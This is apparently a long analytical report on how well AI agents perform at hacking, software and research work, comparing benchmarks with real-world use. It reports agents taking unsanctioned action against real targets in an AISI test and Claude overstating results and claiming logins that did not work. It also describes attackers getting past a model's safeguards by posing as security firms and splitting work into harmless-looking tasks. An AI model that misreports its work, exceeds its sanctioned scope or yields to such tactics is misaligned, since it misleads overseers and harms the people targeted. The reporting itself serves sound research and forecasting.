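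The low scores understated how useful the agents were, because the benchmark requires an agent to trigger one particular flaw, while an attacker or defender can use any flaw. Agents that missed the intended flaw sometimes triggered a previously unknown one. Wang and colleagues then had agents search 431 open-source projects without a description to guide them. They count 34 previously unknown flaws from the whole study, ten of which maintainers had fixed by the time the paper was written.

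CyberGym leaves out other parts of an attack. A crash shows that a weakness exists, but an attacker has to do more work to take control of the machine. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, because standard tools can detect these errors automatically. Many real break-ins start with a stolen password, a badly configured system or a deceived employee.

### Ten professionals and a university network

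In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents and ten security professionals on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and were in everyday use. In penetration testing, an organisation lets outsiders look for ways into its systems so that it can close them. Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and was asked to work for at least ten hours.

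Lin and colleagues built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. A separate component checks each finding before submission. ARTEMIS also periodically summarises its progress and clears its working memory, which let it run for 16 hours, though only the first ten hours counted.

The score added up three numbers for each valid flaw:

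$$\text{score} = \sum_i (D_i + E_i + W_i)$$

*D* is how hard the flaw was to find, *E* is how hard it was to exploit, and *W* is its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. If a participant confirmed a flaw but did not exploit it, the researchers replaced *E* with −0.2*E*, a small penalty for stopping early.

| Agent | Rank out of 15 | Professionals it outscored | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
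|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 9 of 10 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 5 of 10 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | None | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | None | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. Three other agents, not included in the ranking, found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third got stuck while exploring the network.

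ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the score. It would have come second on severity alone and third on technical complexity alone. The human winner had a head start, having explored the public side of the network before receiving a machine to work from. But each set-up ran only once, on one network, so another run could easily have changed the order.

False alarms were a clearer weakness for ARTEMIS. Two of the professionals' 71 combined findings were false, compared with seven of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS set-ups, despite the component that checks findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server had returned a normal response, but the response was just the login page again. A person looking at the screen would have noticed at once, but an agent working alone could waste hours acting on the mistake.

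ARTEMIS could not use graphical interfaces well, and it missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found using one. The same limitation helped it with an old server whose web page would not open in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on the server, but both ARTEMIS set-ups reached it from the command line and exploited it.

Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once, so its main difficulty was recognising what was worth pursuing, not carrying out the attack. It also tended to report a minor flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used one flaw to get further into the network. Benchmarks that name the target in advance test little of this judgement.

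Whether ARTEMIS is cheaper than a person depends on the version. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional tester in the United States. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agent at all times or the IT employee who monitored the network.

The university's IT staff made the test easier because they knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The network was not a hard target either, as all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. The study therefore shows that agents could find serious weaknesses in an ordinary working network, but not that they could do so while someone was trying to stop them.

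### Whether benchmarks understate ability

Lin and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as Cybench ignore much of what matters in real attacks. When they wrote, leading models scored about 50% or less on these tests, yet AI companies were already reporting frequent and successful misuse by attackers.

A benchmark score of 50% is not good evidence that a model is safe, even if it accurately measures the model's skill at solving puzzles, because an attacker can succeed with an unreliable agent. Trying many targets helps in the same way as making many attempts at one challenge. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each target, it has a 96% chance of getting into at least one of 30. Attackers can also pick weak targets and correct the agent's mistakes.

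The results from the university network support their conclusion better. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent scaffold, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, placing seventh, and 19.4 with CyAgent, placing last.

The two scaffolds differ most in how long they can keep working. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, although the network still had many undiscovered flaws. A single hacking challenge barely tests whether a scaffold can manage many tasks over ten hours. For forecasting, this means better scaffolds can narrow the gap between a benchmark and real work even if the benchmark score hardly changes.

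### Attacks that people directed

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with this division of labour:

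| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Selected the organisations |
| Exploring networks | Mapped systems without guidance | Gave the initial instruction |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses and prepared the attack | Approved the attack |
| Going further | Tested stolen logins on other systems | Authorised the use of the logins |
| Taking data | Searched and sorted what it found | Decided what to take and keep |

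People had also built the software that coordinated the agents and gotten past the model's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms and splitting the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

In the two examples that Anthropic breaks down by time, the agent worked for one to six hours and the human operator for 2 to 20 minutes. The agent could probably have managed without the operators if they approved every proposal, but removing them would have ruined the operation if they often rejected bad ones. Anthropic does not give the number of rejections, so its estimate that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work measures how much labour the agent saved and is only a rough indication of how well it would have done alone.

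Some evidence suggests that the operators were needed. Claude often overstated its results, claimed to have logins that did not work, and presented public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its claims carefully, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS, which used some models of the same generation, had the same problem on the university network.

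Later operations relied more on agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and finds that agents directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes. In one, criminals obtained access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another, an espionage group's agents revised its tools whenever security products detected them, while a person mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

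None of these hacking operations used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The operations therefore show what attackers could do with weaker models, and a forecaster can use them to check predictions about frontier models only by allowing for the delay before attackers use those models.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test in July 2026, though the most serious attempts failed. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told them to target those people or organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents of their own.

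### What a rise in attacks measures

In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre warned about AI-assisted attacks in a post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Security companies had also noticed an increase, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

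The agency found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no new abilities from the tools. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person's, but also noisy and easy to detect. According to the agency, ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), an article on the agency's annual review, reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be right if the autumn attacks mostly used old weaknesses. In that case, the rise in attacks came from cheaper and more widely available tools, and it is weak evidence about the ability to find new flaws that the strongest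 models show in tests.

Successful attacks can become more common when attempts get cheaper, even if agents become no more capable of working alone. If an attempt becomes 90% cheaper and attackers spend the same amount, they can make ten times as many attempts, and at the same success rate, about ten times as many will succeed.

Counts also mix different uses of AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one system to another inside a network. Each account adds one to a count of AI-assisted attackers, whether the AI wrote a short program or ran part of a break-in. A single incident can also mix work by agents and people. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns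 of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, notes that some of the autumn attacks gained a foothold that either could then use.

The 2025 espionage group used 30 different attack techniques, and dozens of attackers whom Guru and colleagues rated a medium risk each used about as many. The group stood out because an agent linked the techniques into one operation, which even a more detailed tally of techniques does not show.

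Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer would not appear in the data.

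### Why failures are missing from the record

Successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to become public. Companies often have to explain a loss of customer data, but they have little reason to announce an attack they blocked and may not know that an agent was behind it. AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found.

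This selection can make agents look much more reliable than they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed. If half of the successes become public but only 1% of the failures do, readers will hear of ten successes and about ten failures. The success rate will look like about 50% when it is 2%.

Some successes also go unreported, because a careful intruder may never be noticed. The National Cyber Security Centre could easily detect the noisy attacks of autumn 2026, but it warned that future tools might prioritise stealth. Public reports could then miss the most capable agents while including many clumsy ones, so reporting bias doesn't always make agents look better than they are.

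A report is much more informative when it includes the number of targets. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a "handful". If that means three to five, they succeeded against 10% to 17% of their targets. The 80% to 90% figure that many readers will remember is the share of the work that the agent did, whether or not the attack succeeded.

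## From automatically scored tasks to work that people can use

A break-in has a clear result because the intruder either reaches the data or doesn't. Most software and research work has no such test. Somebody has to read the code or report, decide whether it is good enough, and perhaps maintain it for years. An agent can pass every automatic check and still produce work that the user has to rewrite.

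### What makes research benchmarks clean

On most RE-Bench problems, the agent can run the scoring program itself, so it can try an idea, check whether the problem's single score improves, and keep or drop the change. This suits a model that can quickly try idea after idea. The agent also works with a small amount of code, and nobody has to use that code after the test.

An engineer who speeds up a training script at an AI company has a different job. The new script has to work with the rest of the company's code and with changes that colleagues are making. The speedup also has to hold on training runs far larger than any the engineer can afford to test, and if it doesn't, the company may not find out for weeks.

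### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much their tasks differed from work of this kind. They listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder and gave each task a point for every feature it had. For example, a task gets a point if a mistake can't be undone, if the environment changes by itself, or if the instructions don't explain how the result will be scored. They rated only tasks that take people a minute or longer.

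The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate expected for its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. If two tasks both take a person two hours but one scores four points higher for messiness, agents' success rate should be about 32 percentage points lower on the messier task. Going from an average task to the cleanest research paper would lower the success rate by almost 50 percentage points, assuming the pattern continues beyond the range of the data.

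The main evidence for treating messiness as a delay rather than a barrier is that AI has improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. However, Kwa and colleagues could only compare fairly clean tasks with very clean ones, using models released from 2023 to early 2025. Their comparison could miss a slowdown that begins at a messiness score of 10, where vague goals, other people and irreversible mistakes occur together.

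### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, allows a more direct check because its problems come from real projects whose maintainers can review the agents' work. Epoch AI explains that a model receives the code from before a repair and a description of the problem, then writes a change, called a patch. A program then runs tests that failed before the original repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. These tests don't check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, or breaks something that no test covers.

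METR first compared automatic scoring with human review in 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge into the project. They found missing tests, poor formatting and other quality problems. They estimated that even the code that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. By that estimate, the agent had done much of the work on the tasks it passed, even though none of its code was ready to merge.

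The sample was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. Five models had written the patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

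METR included human patches to measure how consistent the reviewers were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though every one had been merged into the real project. By METR's figures, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing 37 by 68 gives about 55%, so METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of test-passing patches.

The maintainers' fussiness doesn't explain the result. They also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and METR tried counting a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests.

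Maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the problem. The share of rejections for each reason varied by model.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, out of 95 | What the reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Oldest model in the study |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted patches, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem |
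| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few extra accepted patches, but more whose only fault was code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Better code quality than Opus 4 |

Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests rose by only three, but the code got noticeably better. A forecaster who looked only at the test results would have missed most of that improvement.

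The study supports a large gap between test scores and maintainers' reviews, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that gap is growing. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not set a record, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. The study also includes no models from after September 2025.

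METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR looked for this error by having maintainers review 31 failed patches across 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one problem. On SWE-bench Verified, therefore, automatic scoring overstates agents' performance far more often than it understates it.

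Forecasters can't correct for human review by cutting an agent's time horizon in half. Suppose people could use half of an agent's test-passing work at every task length. Even on the easiest tasks, the agent would deliver usable work at most 50% of the time, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon for usable work. By METR's corrected horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 passes the tests on 80% of 70-minute tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks, so it would deliver usable work on 40% and 25% of them, respectively. Opus 4.6 was not in the review, and the share of work that people reject surely varies with task length, so these numbers are only illustrative.

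### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

People can repair an agent's work, so flawed code may still save time. METR tested this in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, lasting about two hours on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

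The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Forecasters should therefore be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The result surprised METR too. As METR notes, the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a solution, checks it, and does the task by hand if the solution is no good. The attempt saves time on average only if

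$$r < p\,T$$

where *r* is the time spent on instructing the agent and checking its work, *p* is the chance that the solution is usable, and *T* is the time the task takes by hand. For a two-hour task and a 40% chance of success, the developer can afford to spend 48 minutes on the agent. If only half of the successes are usable, the limit falls to 24 minutes. A developer who believes the benchmark score will spend too long on the agent and lose time overall.

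The calculation treats a rejected solution as worthless, which is too harsh. It also doesn't cover every reason for the slowdown. These developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The trial measured people working with an assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about agents working alone.

In February 2026, METR reported newer productivity data from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

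The second trial is harder to interpret, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much of their time to count towards each task.

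A trial can miss a large gain if developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the average saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards these data as very weak evidence about how much. The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools tested in early 2025, and no equally clean measurement has replaced it.

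### Tasks that need judgement

Code can at least be checked with automated tests, but for the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also gave models work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, and METR staff graded the designs. The task is a realistic sample of METR's own work, and the graders were the people who would have used the results.

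Press accounts describe the outcome differently. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. These claims differ because a design can contain a useful idea and still not be ready to run. Both also quote METR's own ratings, which sound more favourable. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

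The quoted ratings are safer to rely on than the paraphrases. The two can be consistent if the bar is lower than the standard for actual use, so that a model could clear it without producing anything METR would adopt. Neither account defines the bar. The ratings show clear progress within a year, from a low starting point.

Neither account gives the number of designs METR graded, and "not one" is stronger evidence if that number was large. If METR graded ten and rejected them all, the true share of usable designs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it graded 50, the upper limit would be about 6%.

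In the other task that both accounts describe, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test, a collection of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. A test like this has to use people's ratings as its standard, which works while models are clearly worse than people. Once a model disagrees with the raters for good reasons, the test will count its better judgement as an error.

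METR has also seen weak judgement in open-ended research. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate research task with a looser goal, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

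RE-Bench can't reveal the first of these weaknesses because it gives the agent a measure of success. A researcher who optimises the wrong measure may produce weeks of competent work that nobody needs. METR (2026) now includes Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, in some evaluations. The evidence for the newest models is still mixed. Claude Mythos 5.2 made gains on checkable tasks, but METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

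Training is one likely reason for the difference. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

Forecasters can't yet use these results to calculate a doubling time for judgement tasks as a counterpart to METR's 3.6-month figure, because there are only a few such tasks. The two ratings a year apart, "clearly below" and "borderline above", also aren't on a numerical scale, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

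### The dispute over "the METR graph"

Some critics think the time-horizon chart can't support any forecasts of real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the human completion times unreliable, and concludes that researchers should abandon the chart. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox notes that one of the chart's authors has answered criticism of the methods elsewhere and believes the central findings still hold.

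The two sides agree on most of the facts about how realistic the tasks are. Witkin's list of differences between the tasks and real work comes from METR's paper. When METR published the trend in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. They also wrote that it was unclear how the rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact.

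No model in METR's 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. That is a fair point for anyone deciding whether to use an agent in 2025, but it is less decisive for a forecaster. Success on those tasks was rising about as fast as on the cleaner ones, so a low success rate now could still become a high one in two years.

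Witkin's second argument is that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the study's task families to METR's records and found some risk of this in 21 of them. Solutions were public for 11, and the tasks themselves were public for another ten. When METR dropped its public tasks, most models' horizons barely changed, though Opus 4.6's fell sharply. But the tasks METR dropped make up a smaller share of the collection than the ones Witkin flagged.

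Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. There were only about three successful attempts per task, and METR found many of the participants through its employees' professional contacts. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. The bonus scheme weakens this last point, because the fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average completion time. On a task that took four hours on average, working an extra hour earned one more hour's pay but risked losing a bonus worth four hours' pay. Participants could also move on to other paid tasks, so finishing sooner did not necessarily reduce their total pay.

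The lack of relevant expertise is a stronger objection, because maintainers of METR's own code were much faster than outside contractors. An error that inflated every time horizon by the same proportion would not change the doubling time, but Witkin argues that the error may vary with task length. Experts might save little time on a five-minute task and a great deal on a 30-hour one. The true horizons would then grow more slowly than the chart shows.

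Witkin is right about the direction of the effect, but its size may be modest. Suppose that METR's one-minute tasks do take a minute, that its 30-hour tasks would take a suitable expert only 6.7 hours, and that the error grows steadily between them on a logarithmic scale. Each true horizon, in minutes, is then the measured one raised to the power 0.8. The doubling time is 1/0.8 times as long, so a doubling time of four months becomes five. Correcting a more than fourfold overestimate at the long end would therefore slow the trend by only a fifth.

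Witkin also predicts that the confidence intervals would be enormous if they accounted for uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis widened them only slightly, but it could not correct for a biased choice of participants, and it uses METR's tasks. METR acknowledges that it has added tasks without rigid selection criteria.

There is therefore a stronger case against reading the chart's vertical axis as hours of someone's job than for abandoning the chart. Better measurements of how long people take would settle much of the argument about human baselines, but they would not make the tasks more realistic. To make them realistic, testers need to use work that somebody actually wanted done and ask that person whether the result was useful.

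## What AI companies measure in their own research

Some AI companies now track how often agents finish the real work their researchers give them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on their own use of agents, and Anthropic let METR examine internal data for eleven weeks. Without help, agents reliably finish only short jobs, far shorter than their benchmark horizons suggest. Even so, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

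### How OpenAI scores its researchers' tasks

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by the estimated time a person would need to do them.

Leaving out uncertain cases could skew the measured success rate a lot. If 35 of 100 clear cases were successes and another 50 cases were uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 57%.

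Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

A follow-up on November 18, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", counts tasks that agents completed without any intervention. The first two rows of the table below show the rates for March and October, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are estimates from a logistic curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two success rates for each month. The estimates treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges.

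| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmarks, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. In log-odds, success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became shallower.

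The 80% estimates are fragile because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16.

The "jagged frontier" in the title refers to how unevenly agents perform. OpenAI estimates that they succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involve writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks people request. If researchers requested only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring fell from 40% to 20%, the average would drop from 47% to 36% even if the agents stayed the same.

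OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks are much longer than the 50% horizon of about two hours, but the intern works under human direction, and the horizon counts only work without intervention.

### Naam's comparison

The gap ratio is an agent's time horizon on benchmarks divided by its time horizon on actual work, at the same success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) estimates it at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, both at 80% success. The Google figure draws on the Gemini 4 Argon model card, dated October 13 on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

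These two ratios use matching models on both sides of the comparison. Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model anywhere on September 1. The resulting ratios of 133 and 177 imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's October success rates imply a similar horizon for the company, 16 minutes.

Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. The causes of the ratio matter more to a forecaster than its size. Some, such as vague goals and a large code base, are real obstacles to autonomy, while others come from how the two horizons are measured.

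### How much of the gap comes from measurement

Naam did not have METR horizons for all these models, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a five-point increase corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The horizon estimated from the top of that interval is about 2.6 times the horizon estimated from the bottom.

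METR's November update gives a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which allows a rough check of these estimates. For the models discussed earlier, METR's 50% horizons have been 4 to 10 times its 80% horizons, so the 80% horizon should be around 4 to 10 hours. Dividing that by 12 minutes gives a gap ratio of 20 to 50. Naam's ratio of 33 is well within that range, but the 26.7-hour estimate looks too high, and so do the ratios of 133 and 177 based on it.

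The gap is smaller at 50% success. If OpenAI's researchers were mostly using a model with a 40-hour benchmark horizon in October, that horizon was about 18 times the implied internal horizon of 2.2 hours.

The two kinds of horizon may also be based on different people's times. METR uses the times of people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI, in its September post, mentions only the time a human would take. If OpenAI means one of its own researchers, much of the gap could disappear, because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. Dividing the ratio of 33 by those figures reduces it to between about 2 and 7. This is the largest known source of doubt about the comparison, and OpenAI could resolve it by having newcomers attempt a sample of its internal tasks.

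METR and OpenAI also measure success differently. METR scores tasks automatically, while OpenAI counts a task as unsuccessful if a person had to intervene, even if only to give a short answer to a question. But the classifier could record a success for working code that is hard to maintain, because the researcher may accept it without comment.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the success rate. But starting an agent takes little effort, so they may also try tasks it will probably fail. OpenAI found that researchers delegated more higher-level and longer tasks as 2026 went on. If tasks also became harder within each time group, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

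Naam's essay responds to three criticisms: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. The second criticism affects the comparison with the best model from any company, but not a comparison that uses the same model on both sides.

Impossible tasks could greatly lower the estimated 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks that researchers gave to agents were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing or the idea could not work, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With that 15% removed from OpenAI's October figures, the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 34. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even an agent that completed every possible task would score below 80% overall, so it would have no 80% horizon.

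Naam's claim that the gap is growing also depends on the success rate. Between March and October, OpenAI's implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold, so the gap widened by about half. At an 80% success rate, the gap widened much more because OpenAI's internal horizon barely changed.

Some of the gap is surely real. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgement. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, is an example of easily verified work, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. A benchmark made mostly of such work will give a longer time horizon than the tasks in a researcher's ordinary week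 would.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, but METR has studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

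*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access.

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in the models' scores, not for the choice of models or statistical method.

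The estimate depends on the shape of the fitted trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, refits METR's graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a steeper line. This version also fits the data quite well.

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
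| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower result when all developers are included, without settling on either. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

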